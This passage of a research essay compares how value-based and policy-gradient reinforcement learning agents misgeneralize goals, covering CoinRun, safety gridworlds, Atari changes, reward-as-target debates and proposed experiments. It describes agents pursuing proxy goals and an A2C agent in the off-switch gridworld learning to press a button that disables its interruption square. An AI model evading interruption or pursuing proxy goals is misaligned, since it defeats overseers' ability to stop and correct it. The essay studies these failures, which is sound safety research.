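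After the end wall was made permeable, the critic's value in a typical episode was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor consistent with the critic would have stayed there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The agent's behavioural goal was therefore to move right, but its critic assigned the highest values to states at the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, meaning that they tend to learn different patterns when several fit the training data equally well.

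"Goal" may be too strong a word for what the actor learned. In training, the episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it never practiced deciding what to do next. Moving right had nearly always been a good choice. A fixed habit of moving right would explain the walk through the wall as well as a goal would.

More training with the permeable wall would probably reduce the disagreement between the policy and the critic by changing both. A step from a high-valued state to a low-valued one without a reward has a negative estimated advantage, so PPO would make that step less likely. The critic's value at the wall would also fall, because the agent never receives a reward there.

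### What a greedy agent would do with that critic

PPO's critic can't choose actions on its own, because it estimates the value of the current screen but not of the screens that would follow a step left or right. To act greedily on these estimates, an agent would also need a model that predicts the next screen for each action. It could then move towards the highest-valued screen, which would take it past the coin and keep it at the wall.

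A model that also predicted rewards correctly could change the outcome. In the corridor with the moved coin, an agent with this model would add the true reward for each action to the discounted value of the next square. In square 3, this gives 10 for grabbing the coin and 8.1 for a step right, so the agent would take the coin even though its value estimates don't depend on it. A DQN agent can't make this correction, because its action values already include an estimate of the immediate reward.

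DQN's values might also differ from those of PPO's critic, since the two learn differently. Someone would have to train a value-based agent and test it at a permeable wall to find out what it would do there.

### Can values and actions diverge in a value-based agent?

A value-based agent has no separate actor, so if it acts greedily, its behaviour in any single state matches its values there. But nothing guarantees that the value it assigns to the chosen action is consistent with its values in the next state.

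Suppose a DQN agent stands at a permeable wall, and its network assigns a value of 9.9 to moving right and lower values to every other action. Beyond the wall, the highest action value is 2. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reward, the value of moving right should be 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The agent will still walk from a state valued at 9.9 to one valued at 2, much as the PPO agent did. If the highest-valued action beyond the wall is to move left, the agent will go back and forth through the wall forever.

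Training tends to reduce such mismatches because bootstrapping compares each action value with the value of what follows. But it makes this comparison only for transitions in the replay buffer, and ordinary training levels contain no permeable walls. A well-trained value-based agent is probably less prone to these mismatches on familiar levels than PPO, whose actor and critic learn from different objectives, but this advantage may disappear on new levels.

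Values can also be perfectly consistent with each other and still be wrong about the return. In the corridor with the moved coin, each value is consistent with the next. The network predicts a return of 6.56 from the start, but the agent gets no reward.

Exploration further weakens the link between an agent's value estimates and its actions. An epsilon-greedy agent sometimes takes a random action regardless of its estimates, and two parallel copies of EDE can act differently on the same estimates because they explore with different strengths. During training, the UCB agent in Jiang and colleagues' small grid world behaved as if its goal was to try new things, but its greedy policy afterwards took the best route to the reward. Anyone who assigns a goal to such an agent has to specify whether they mean the exploratory policy or the greedy one.

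### Is reward itself the goal?

An agent could also pursue reward itself, instead of the coin or the wall. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main goal is reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

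Turner argues that reward changes the network during training so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, which doesn't require the network to represent reward or aim for it. We also can't conclude that an agent aims for reward just because training selects for high reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Similarly, training in CoinRun selects just as strongly for reaching the end of the level as for reaching the coin.

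In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free agents don't use a model to predict the results of their actions. DQN is also model-free, but it isn't a policy-gradient method, so the essay doesn't directly cover it. Turner allows that the choice of algorithm might affect whether an agent comes to pursue reward. Turner later wrote in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that the essay was not about specification gaming, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend.

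The essay discusses one value-based method, value iteration, which keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates each value from its neighbours. A huge reward anywhere in the table eventually raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach it. The final policy is therefore guaranteed to collect at least that much reward, however far away the huge reward is. Turner argues that this guarantee requires conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent can't safely try everything.

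This answer also applies to DQN, whose buffer contains only what the agent has experienced. A DQN agent can't learn the value of a distant reward it never reaches. Even a complete table for the training levels wouldn't determine how a network rates the screens of a new level. A policy that collects the most reward in training can still have the wall as its goal, as the corridor agent does.

In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network, would then usually favour a system that chooses actions this way. Turner replies that gradient descent searches for high-reward policies in plain policy-gradient methods but not in DQN, whose updates reduce errors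 in its predictions using data from its own earlier behaviour. If the wall predicts the return as well as the coin does, those updates don't push the agent to prefer the coin.

Turner and Jacob Cannell disagree about agents that can foresee how training would change them. Turner argues that such an agent could avoid a highly rewarding blueberry, much as a person avoids a vice, because eating it would change what the agent pursues later. Cannell replies that an agent able to predict this could also predict the reward and would go for the blueberry. Cannell bets that EfficientZero, an agent that plans with a learned model and learned values, would go for it, but reports no test. DQN can't foresee its own training, so neither argument applies to it directly. It also can't avoid the blueberry completely, because some of its exploration is random.

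In the online discussion *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, one contributor argues that the Go program AlphaGo pursues reward because it picks the move with the highest estimated value plus an exploration bonus. By that standard, EDE and every greedy DQN agent would also pursue reward. But these agents maximize an estimate of the return, which can differ from the actual return. AlphaGo partly checks its estimates by simulating games to the end, where the rules determine who has won. A DQN agent on a new level has no comparable check.

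In the same discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents can't be cleanly divided by algorithm. The example has two levers, only one of which pays. A network without memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it even if the payout moves to the right lever after training has stopped. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained with the same algorithm while the payout switches back and forth and its past rewards are part of its input. After a switch, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes to the other, with no further training. REINFORCE can therefore produce an agent that keeps track of where the reward is, or one that doesn't.

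The same contrast should hold for value-based agents. A DQN agent without memory would have learned a value of 1 for the left lever and would keep pulling it. With memory and suitable training, it could learn that the left lever is worth little after several failures. But memory alone isn't enough, since Shah and colleagues' agents had it and still ran past the coin.

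## Tests of shortcuts in both families

A few studies have trained value-based and policy-gradient agents on the same small grid world or Atari game, then changed something both agents could have relied on. None moved the coin in CoinRun or the cheese in Maze, so they are better evidence about shortcuts in general than about wrong goals. In one study the value-based agent did much better than the policy-gradient agent, which is surprising given the Procgen scores.

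### Shortcuts that come from habit

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) explains policy confounding, in which an agent's own habits make a feature predictive, though it would not be if the agent behaved differently. In the paper's example, an office robot fetches coffee through a corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. It can therefore learn to make copies whenever it is in the printer room, without checking the order. If the corridor is blocked and the robot has to go through the printer room to get coffee, it comes back with copies instead.

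Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent's network takes into account. A policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\operatorname{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if there is a similar mismatch in what happens next. The left side is the reward for action $a$ in those states that look like $s$ to the agent and that it reaches by following its policy. On the right, the do-operator puts the agent in any state that looks like $s$, however it got there. If the robot looks only at which room it is in, making copies in the printer room always pays while it keeps to its habits. It doesn't always pay if someone can put the robot there with an order for coffee.

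One of the three test worlds is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of that colour. It gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the network also receives earlier observations, so the agent can remember it. Once the agent always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can infer it from its position. In the test, the agent slides on a patch of ice from one path to the other.

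Suau and colleagues trained DQN and PPO ten times each and tested them throughout training. PPO's test return rose, then fell once the agent had settled on its preferred paths. DQN's return stayed optimal with and without the ice, long after its policy had stopped changing. The pattern was the same in the two other worlds. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It can't see whether it has the key, and the test starts it near the door without the key. In Diversion, an obstacle forces the agent off its usual row and onto one it normally never visits.

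PPO learned the right rule and then lost it. Suau and colleagues swapped the colour of the signal in the network's input and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the swap changed them a lot at the far end of the upper path, but after 100,000 steps it had an effect only at the start.

It is harder to tell whether PPO was pursuing a wrong goal. An agent that slides onto the purple path and walks to the purple goal might be heading for whichever goal its path leads to, or it might be looking for the goal that matches the signal but have a false belief about which signal it saw. The same two explanations are possible for an agent in Key2Door that walks up to a locked door without the key. The failure in Diversion looks more like a loss of skill, because the game has only one goal and the agent ignores which row it is in. The published results are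 curves of average return, which don't distinguish between these cases.

### Old data or value learning?

DQN's robustness in these worlds depended on its data. Its replay buffer held 100,000 steps, apparently the whole training run, including the first 20,000 steps, when the rate of random actions fell from 100 per cent to zero. DQN therefore kept learning from episodes in which the agent had wandered onto the lower path after a green signal, where position did not indicate the right goal.

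When Suau and colleagues cut the buffer to the last 10,000 steps, DQN's test return in the Frozen T-Maze fell as well. By step 30,000, a buffer of that size contains only greedy play. Buffer size also affected DQN in the other two worlds. DQN learned values the same way with either buffer, so value learning alone can't explain why its return didn't fall with the larger one.

Random actions during training could replace the varied older experience that a large buffer keeps. When 10 per cent of its actions stayed random through the end of exploration and afterwards, DQN did well in the Frozen T-Maze even with the small buffer. PPO's test return stopped falling in the same maze when random actions replaced 20 per cent of its own. In Key2Door, however, the added randomness didn't help. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up, gives figures that suggest why. In a version of the game with two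 actions, an agent that errs on one step in ten has the key on 99.9 per cent of its visits to the last square. Visits without the key are probably too rare for the agent to learn much from them.

The large buffer is also hard to reproduce in longer training. EDE's buffer holds only 4 per cent of a training run on Procgen, while even the small buffer in the Frozen T-Maze held about 10 per cent. EDE can make up for this by continuing to explore, but the buffer doesn't keep the agent's earliest play.

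The follow-up also shows that a policy-gradient agent can avoid these shortcuts without replay. Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE in the same three worlds, weighting each action by either its return or its advantage. Both versions are policy-gradient agents, although the paper calls the return weight a Q-value. The table shows the two weights for a step to the right from the last square of Key2Door, when the network uses only the agent's position.

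| | Weight by return | Weight by advantage, agent acts correctly 50% of the time | Weight by advantage, agent acts correctly 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

With returns as weights, every success makes stepping right more likely and a failure has no effect, so the agent learns to step right whether or not it has the key. With advantages, the successes count for almost nothing once they have become routine, while a rare failure counts for a lot. Suau proves that this holds in general:

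$$A_\Phi(s,a) = \left(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\right)\left(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\right)$$

Here $P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often this state-action pair occurs among all the pairs the agent can't tell apart, and $\tilde Q$ is the average return of the other pairs. More common pairs get smaller weights.

PPO and REINFORCE did well in the tests when they used advantages and badly when they used returns. But PPO had also used advantages in the 2023 experiments, where it failed. Suau attributes that failure to most PPO code normalizing the advantages in each batch, which rescales them to a standard spread. If a batch contains only visits with the key, normalization enlarges the tiny advantages to ordinary size. Consistent with this explanation, PPO failed the test in Key2Door with normalization and passed it without.

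So PPO may have lost to DQN because of a routine detail of PPO's code. This explanation partly overlaps with the one about varied data. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents that used advantages kept following many different paths to the goals, while those that used returns settled on one path per signal. The agents that used advantages may have retained the signal partly because it was still useful in their own play. The theorem also assumes that the returns come at least partly from actual play, so it doesn't apply to DQN, whose estimates all come from its network.

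Neither remedy can be expected to work in CoinRun, because the agent cannot move the coin. A buffer of any size, filled from the normal levels, therefore contains no coin in the middle of a level. In the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, an agent breaks the coincidence between position and signal whenever it wanders.

### Rainbow and A2C in the safety gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compared Rainbow with A2C, an on-policy actor-critic agent without PPO's clipping. In the lava world, the agent must cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point with each step. The researchers trained the agents on a single layout, then tested them with the bridge moved one square up or down.

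After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the test and A2C −78.5. Some agents spent the whole 100-step episode bumping into a wall, which scores −100, while others ran straight at the lava. Both families lost skill because they had only ever seen the bridge in one place. Nothing in their training taught them to look for it, and replaying that data could not have helped. The six-point difference between two such poor scores is weak evidence of any difference between the families.

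Later agents have succeeded at the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reran it with language models trained by GRPO, a policy-gradient method that has no critic. Their validation scores rose almost in step with their training scores. These models had already learned a lot from text, so comparing them with A2C isn't fair, but policy-gradient methods evidently don't always fail in the lava world.

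Rainbow and A2C did differ in two other worlds, neither of which involves a shift after training. In the off-switch world, the way to the goal crosses a square that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the square by taking a longer route to press a button. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow didn't. When an interruption overrode Rainbow's move, the update credited the result to the forced action and left the value of the intended action unchanged, so interruptions didn't make the direct route look worse. Leike and colleagues had to adjust Rainbow's code slightly to get this result.

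The second difference came in a room where an opponent hides the reward in whichever of two boxes the agent seems less likely to choose. A2C learned to choose at random, which is nearly optimal. Rainbow walked into a wall and waited for a random exploratory move to take it left or right. This worked until its exploration rate fell to 1 per cent. At that rate, if all four directions are equally likely, a random step left or right comes about once in 200 steps, but an episode lasts at most 100.

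Another of these worlds separates the effects of value learning and off-policy learning more cleanly than any comparison with A2C could. The agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50 points, but the whisky makes it act randomly 90 per cent of the time. Leike and colleagues ran Rainbow there with two update rules. The usual Q-learning update treated the whisky as 5 extra points with no drawback, and Rainbow drank it. With the Sarsa update, Rainbow learned to walk around the whisky.

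Both versions learned only values, but they behaved differently because one estimated the returns of an ideal greedy policy and the other those of its own error-prone policy. The length of the targets also mattered. Rainbow's usual targets add up three real rewards before bootstrapping, and with them the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so Leike and colleagues had to switch them off.

### Simplified Atari games

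Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested more agents on harder tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They overwrote the memory of Atari games to make changes that should leave a game no harder, and often easier, for anyone who understands it. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Human players practised on the original games and then did much better on the changed version in 11 of 15 games.

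The value-based agents included DQN and two descendants, M-DQN and i-DQN. The policy-gradient agents were PPO and IMPALA, the actor-critic agent that the network used on Procgen is named after. All had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The table shows scores on the original game, then on the changed one.

| Game and change | DQN | M-DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
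| Pong, opponent stands still | 19, then −15 | 20, then −16 | 19, then −18 | 18, then −15 | 9, then 6 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669, then 19 | 13,588, then 81 | 14,269, then 15 | 13,525, then 0 | 6,244, then 0 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92, then −2 | 95, then −2 | 96, then −2 | 99, then −1 | 94, then −3 |
| Fishing Derby, fish on different sides | 32, then −90 | 42, then −94 | 32, then 20 | 41, then −98 | 34, then 27 |
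| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173, then 475 | 6,183, then 820 | 3,225, then 1,037 | 1,406, then 1,158 | 11,514, then 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 59,269, then 50,838 | 63,181, then 58,931 | 55,411, then 9,726 | 29,288, then 15,781 | 166,881, then 171,169 |

The results don't follow the division between value-based and policy-gradient agents. The scores of DQN, which is value-based, and PPO, which is policy-gradient, both collapse in the first four games. In Space Invaders, PPO keeps 82 per cent of its score and DQN only 11 per cent, but in Star Gunner DQN keeps 86 per cent and PPO 54. i-DQN, which is also value-based, does far better than DQN in Fishing Derby but far worse in Star Gunner.

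IMPALA held up best overall, although it too lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its correction for slightly outdated data, its many parallel copies and its smoother policy updates may have helped. Its network may also have contributed. According to the main text, IMPALA was the only one of these agents with a larger network, but the appendix lists an IMPALA-style network for PPO too. If the appendix is right, the network can't be the whole reason, because PPO did much worse.

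In Pong, the shortcut is to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a PPO agent that moves the wrong way and misses the ball when the opponent is invisible. This is a failure of skill, because the agent has lost track of the ball. The link between paddle and ball comes from the game rather than the agent's habits, as with the coin in CoinRun, so it is unsurprising that DQN's replayed data didn't help.

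The agents' behavior in Kangaroo could reflect their goals. The player is supposed to climb to her joey, but she also earns points for collecting fruit and punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents put fighting before the rescue. When the monkeys were removed, the agents scored almost nothing. They may have had nothing left to pursue, or the unfamiliar scene may have disrupted their play. Even if their goal was to punch monkeys, it wouldn't be a proxy goal in the sense of the CoinRun experiments, because punching monkeys earned reward during training.

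### No moved coin for DQN

Searches of preprints, including those from 2025 and 2026, found no study that moved the coin, the cheese or a similar goal for a DQN-type agent. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes fairly close. It tests DQN, A2C and PPO in one grid world and changes the starting side, makes the obstacles move or alters the size of the rewards. But reaching the target earns the reward before and after each change, so these tests would not distinguish an agent with a proxy goal.

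One possible exception is Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online post about such examples, reports that the agents at first chopped as many trees as they could and only later learned to spare the last six or so. The post doesn't name the learning algorithm, and even if it was value-based, the post describes no policy-gradient agent to compare it with.

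Newer experiments on goals still use PPO. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a PPO agent in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help. Asking improved its results, but methods based on the agent's internal state requested help only after it had made mistakes. Trinh and Nguyen found signs that the network didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent could not have noticed that the coin was in an unusual place. It is unknown whether a DQN agent's network would represent the coin.

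The most thorough method so far was used on PPO agents but would be easy to apply to DQN. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents also had to find a second object in a later stage. Brown and Young then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score for each object predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did.

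Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second stage, even for features that the second object didn't have. A replay buffer might make such preferences last longer, because it would keep supplying transitions in which the first object gave reward. Emptying the buffer between stages for half of the DQN agents would show how much of the effect came from old data and how much from learning values.

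## From lower scores to wrong goals: the argument tested

Without a moved-coin test of a value-based agent, anyone who thinks the two families learn different goals has to argue from their scores. The argument might run like this:

1. Value-based agents do worse than policy-gradient agents on unseen levels, even when their training returns are equal.
2. Learning values causes this.
3. The same cause influences which of two coinciding features, such as the coin and the end wall, an agent takes as its goal.
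4. Both kinds of agent stay competent when the features separate, so their behaviour shows which feature they took.

Therefore the two families misgeneralize goals differently.

There is some evidence for each premise, but the argument needs all four to be true. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

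### Worse transfer at equal training return

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Jumper, Leaper and Ninja, where EDE learned its training levels about as well as the strongest methods based on PPO but scored lower on new ones. Most of the differences were modest, and there was almost no difference in BossFight.

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) compared DQN and PPO on all 16 Procgen games with the same choice of image encoders, the layers that turn the screen into features. DQN scored substantially lower overall. The PPO agent used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of the usual 0.999, so PPO doesn't need the longer horizon to outscore DQN. But the study didn't match the agents' training returns, so DQN's lower scores aren't evidence that it transfers worse.

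EDE seems closely matched with PPO itself on Heist, where the two had almost the same training return and EDE scored a point lower on new levels. That difference is weak evidence of how much skill each agent transferred, because both scored below the 3.15 that Keshari found purely random play averages on new Heist levels. Even after 25 million steps, when their training return had reached 6.94, Keshari's own PPO agents averaged 3.00 on new levels, no better than random play.

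That difference is also smaller than the effect of how an agent chooses its actions. After 8 million steps, Keshari's PPO agents scored 2.88 on new Heist levels when they sampled their actions and 0.45 when they always took the most probable one. EDE's released test code takes the highest-valued action at least 95 per cent of the time. EDE may therefore have done worse than PPO in Heist because of how it chose its actions rather than what it had learned.

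The premise that value-based agents, as a group, generalize worse than policy-gradient agents has become harder to defend since August 2026, when Chen and colleagues presented a value-based agent that at least matches PPO's average on new levels. But it is still true that, in some games, one good value-based agent transferred less of what it had learned than comparable policy-gradient agents did.

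### Is learning values the cause?

Experiments on actor-critic agents provide some of the most direct evidence for the second premise. DAAC, for example, scored lower on new levels of most games when its policy network also had to predict values, but its training scores fell too.

The main difficulty is that researchers have greatly improved value-based agents without giving up value learning. Jiang and colleagues almost tripled QR-DQN's median score, mainly by changing how it explored. Trumpp and colleagues changed only the encoder, averaging each final feature map into a single number instead of passing every number in it to the next layer. This raised DQN's scores on both training and new levels, and also helped PPO. If exploration and the encoder matter this much, both must be held fixed before anyone can attribute a difference between DQN and PPO to value learning.

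The 2026 agent doesn't help isolate the cause, because it combines several changes. Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately only on four Atari games, so it isn't known which parts matter on Procgen. Their rule against repeating a rewarded action clearly helped in one Atari game and made less difference in the others.

A defender of the premise could reply that all these improvements compensate for a weakness that value learning creates, and that may be partly right. In the small grid world where agents had nothing to overfit, a Q-learner with one-step updates and poor exploration did badly, but fixing either problem helped a lot. Value learning may well do harm when combined with narrow data and short updates, but that claim is weaker than the premise and doesn't apply to every value-based agent.

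### Would the same cause change the goal?

Langosco and colleagues provide the best reason to believe the third premise. The actor and critic of their CoinRun agent trained on the same levels, yet the actor learned to move right and the critic learned to assign high value to being at the end wall. What a network has to predict may therefore affect which proxy it learns. Estimating value requires information about how far away the reward is, and the end wall is a good sign that it is close, whereas choosing an action requires only the direction to move. A DQN agent might then head for the wall, while a PPO agent just keeps moving right.

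But neither the actor nor the critic learned to give much weight to the coin. Agents that followed either proxy would run past a coin in the middle of a level, so they would score alike on the standard shifted test. Agents with different proxies can therefore have the same rate of goal misgeneralization.

The premise also requires that whatever lowers the scores of value-based agents affects their choice of goal. The causes that researchers have proposed are weakly connected to that choice, at least in CoinRun.

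| Proposed cause | How it could lower scores on new levels | Would it favour the wall over the coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Value overfitting | Unfamiliar backgrounds distort the value estimates | No clear reason, since every training level has both a coin and a wall |
| Too little interference | Learning about one screen doesn't help on similar ones | No clear reason; a loss of skill seems likelier |
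| Narrow exploration | The agent hasn't practised unusual situations | Only where the agent's own actions can separate the features, and it can't move the coin |
| Greedy choice of actions | The agent repeats its mistakes | No; it may get stuck before it reaches either |

Whether an agent prefers colour or shape may depend more on the pictures and the network than on the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent to reach a yellow line, and it usually went for the yellow gem, which suggests a preference for colour. Brown and Young trained PPO agents to find coloured shapes in a different set of mazes, and these usually followed shape, so the same algorithm can evidently produce either preference.

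The encoder could affect whether an agent learns a proxy based on position. Trumpp and colleagues moved the characters around the screen and found that their averaging encoder made a PPO agent's choices depend less on exactly where things were. They didn't test proxies, but it might be harder for an agent with this encoder to learn "go to the top right corner" in Maze, whether it learned values or a policy.

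Brown and Young's work suggests a direct test of the premise. They model how training on one object changes the value an agent places on others. In a simplified form of their result, an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully on an object with features $g$ will value another object with features $x$ at this fraction of the first object's value:

$$\frac{x^\top K g}{g^\top K g}$$

Here $x$ and $g$ are lists of ones and zeros that record which colours and shapes an object has. The table $K$ gives how strongly training on one feature raises the value of that feature and of the others. Suppose an agent trains on a red cross, and $K$ has a 3 for crosses, a 1 for red and zeros for any effect of one feature on another. A blue cross then gets three quarters of the red cross's value, and a red ring gets one quarter.

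Brown and Young fitted one such table to all their PPO agents and named DQN as an important case for future work. Researchers could train DQN agents on the same objects and fit a second table. If the two tables matched, that would count against the third premise, at least for colour and shape. If they differed, researchers would still need to show that whichever difference between the algorithms caused this also lowers scores on ordinary levels.

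### Staying competent when the features separate

The last premise is hard to test in practice. Langosco and colleagues built their Procgen tests of goals from CoinRun, Maze and Heist, and EDE scored lower than PPO on new levels of all three. Weak skill can hide a wrong goal. If a value-based agent falls into a pit halfway through a CoinRun level, there is no way to tell whether it would have gone for the coin or the wall.

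The obstacle is smaller in CoinRun than in the other two games. EDE reached the coin on about two thirds of new levels, so its choice would still be visible on many levels. The agents in the goal tests trained on far more levels than EDE did. That much variety might give a value-based agent the skills it needs, or it might overwhelm the agent, as it seems to have overwhelmed Rainbow in many games.

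Researchers could also use easier tests. DQN kept its skill in the small worlds where Suau and colleagues tested shortcuts, and it might also be able to solve the 5-by-5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek. The obstacle comes from the games and agents that researchers have used so far, and nothing suggests that value-based agents can never be competent enough to test.

### Two agents with the same return

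Even when both agents can finish many levels, their scores may not reveal a difference in goals. Suppose two agents play the same 100 CoinRun levels with the coin moved:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the coin | 40 | 40 |
| Passes the coin and reaches the wall | 50 | 15 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 10 | 45 |
| Average return | 4 | 4 |
| Share of finished levels that end at the wall | 56% | 27% |

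A and B earn equal returns, but A fails mostly by running past the coin and B mostly by not finishing the level. Counting only finished levels seems to correct for this difference. A went to the wall in 50 of its 90 finished levels and B in 15 of its 55, so A appears about twice as likely to pursue the wrong goal.

That conclusion can be wrong. Suppose neither agent pursues the coin, and B can finish only the 55 easiest levels. These are short and flat, and in 40 of them the coin lies in the agent's path. Both agents hit the coin by accident in those 40 and reach the wall in the other 15. A also finishes 35 harder levels, where the coin is always on a side platform, and it goes to the wall in all of them. This produces exactly the numbers in the table, although the two agents have the same goal. A looks worse only because it can finish the harder levels, where an agent that ignores the coin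 misses it.

Comparing only the levels that both agents finished would remove the false difference, since each went to the wall in 15 of those 55. But it wouldn't show what B would do in harder levels if it had the skill to finish them. If both agents had finished all 100 levels, A would have gone to the wall in 50 to 60 of them and B in 15 to 60. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the outcomes alone which agent is more inclined to ignore the coin.

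Leaving out unskilled agents can cause the same problem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made agents choose between a red line and a green line, only those that preferred red had lost some skill. A researcher who kept only the most skilled agents would therefore have overestimated the preference for green.

### Do more capable agents misgeneralize more?

If poor skill hides wrong goals, more capable agents will show them more often, even if they are no more likely to learn them. If agent B became better at platforming and nothing else changed, it would reach the wall in more levels. Similarly, PPO might show more goal misgeneralization in CoinRun than EDE simply because it plays better.

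When some training levels separate the coin from the wall, a higher training return can be evidence against a wrong goal. Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, and an agent heading for the wall hits half of those coins by accident. That agent misses only 1 per cent of all the coins by ignoring them. An agent that collects 99.5 per cent therefore can't be ignoring the coin in every level, but one that collects 94 per cent could be. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses the same reasoning.

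The weaker agent may still have the right goal. It might go for every coin and miss 6 per cent of them because it falls into pits.

### A comparison that could support the conclusion

A useful experiment would start with agents that have learned their training levels equally well. Researchers could train each agent until it collects, say, 95 per cent of the coins in those levels. The slower learner will then have seen more data, so they should also compare the agents after the same number of training steps.

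The next requirement is a test of skill in which the goals don't conflict. Non-distinguishing levels, such as the normal levels of CoinRun, suit this well because an agent that fails one lacks the skill for it, whether it was trying to reach the coin or the wall.

Each test level could come in three versions with the same layout:

- The coin is at the right-hand end, which tests skill.
- The coin is somewhere else and visible, which tests the goal.
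- The coin is in that same place but invisible, which shows how often the agent hits it by accident.

Both agents should play all three versions of the same levels. The main comparison would use levels whose normal version both agents finish reliably, with results for the other levels reported alongside it. Subtracting the third version's coin rate from the second's shows how strongly the coin attracts an agent. In the example with agents A and B, the difference would be zero for both.

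A coin on a high platform can still be harder to reach than the wall. To check for this, researchers could give copies of each agent a little extra training with moved coins and see whether they quickly learn to collect them, as the stricter definition of Shah and colleagues requires.

Skill also needs a suitable measure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the average number of steps to reach an object, but they note that an agent that solves most levels quickly and gets stuck in the rest can have an average of 200 steps and a median of 4. This was rare in their experiments but could be more common with greedy value-based agents, which tend to repeat their mistakes. It would be safer to record, as Brown and Young did, whether the agent reaches one object, the other, or neither before time runs out in each episode.

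If the families still differed, a second set of experiments would have to find out why by changing one feature at a time.

| Feature | Versions to compare | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | DQN with a large buffer and with a small one | Exploration and number of updates |
| Exploration | QR-DQN with random actions and with a bonus for uncertainty | Network, buffer and targets |
| Bootstrapping | A value network with one-step targets and with complete returns | The recorded games and the policy whose values it learns |
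| Separate networks | PPO with a shared network and with separate ones for actor and critic | Total network size and training data |
| Choice of action | The same trained agents, sampling and greedy | Everything else |

Comparing networks trained with and without bootstrapping isolates its effect only if both learn the values of the same policy. Complete returns from old games reflect the policies that played those games, whereas Q-learning estimates the values of the greedy policy. Replacing complete returns with Q-learning would therefore change the policy being evaluated as well as introduce bootstrapping. Replay should matter most in games where an agent's own play can separate the features, as it could in the Frozen T-Maze but not in CoinRun.

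The choice of test levels can also change a result. Keshari compared two image encoders on three random draws of new Heist levels. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the encoders were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher who used only one draw might therefore have reported a significant difference or no significant difference, depending on the draw. Keshari recommends fixing the random draws and choosing the statistical tests before looking at the results.

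### How many agents would be enough

A researcher could train one DQN agent and one PPO agent, test each in 10,000 levels and get very precise percentages for those two agents. The results would show very little about value-based and policy-gradient agents in general, because another training run might produce an agent with a different goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in simple mazes and tested them in over 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, they changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to find a yellow line on a black background and were then tested on the same 1,000 new levels, each with a red line and a green line. About as many agents preferred red as preferred green, and many had no strong preference. This fits the idea that agents can find yellow through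 either the red or the green colour channel.

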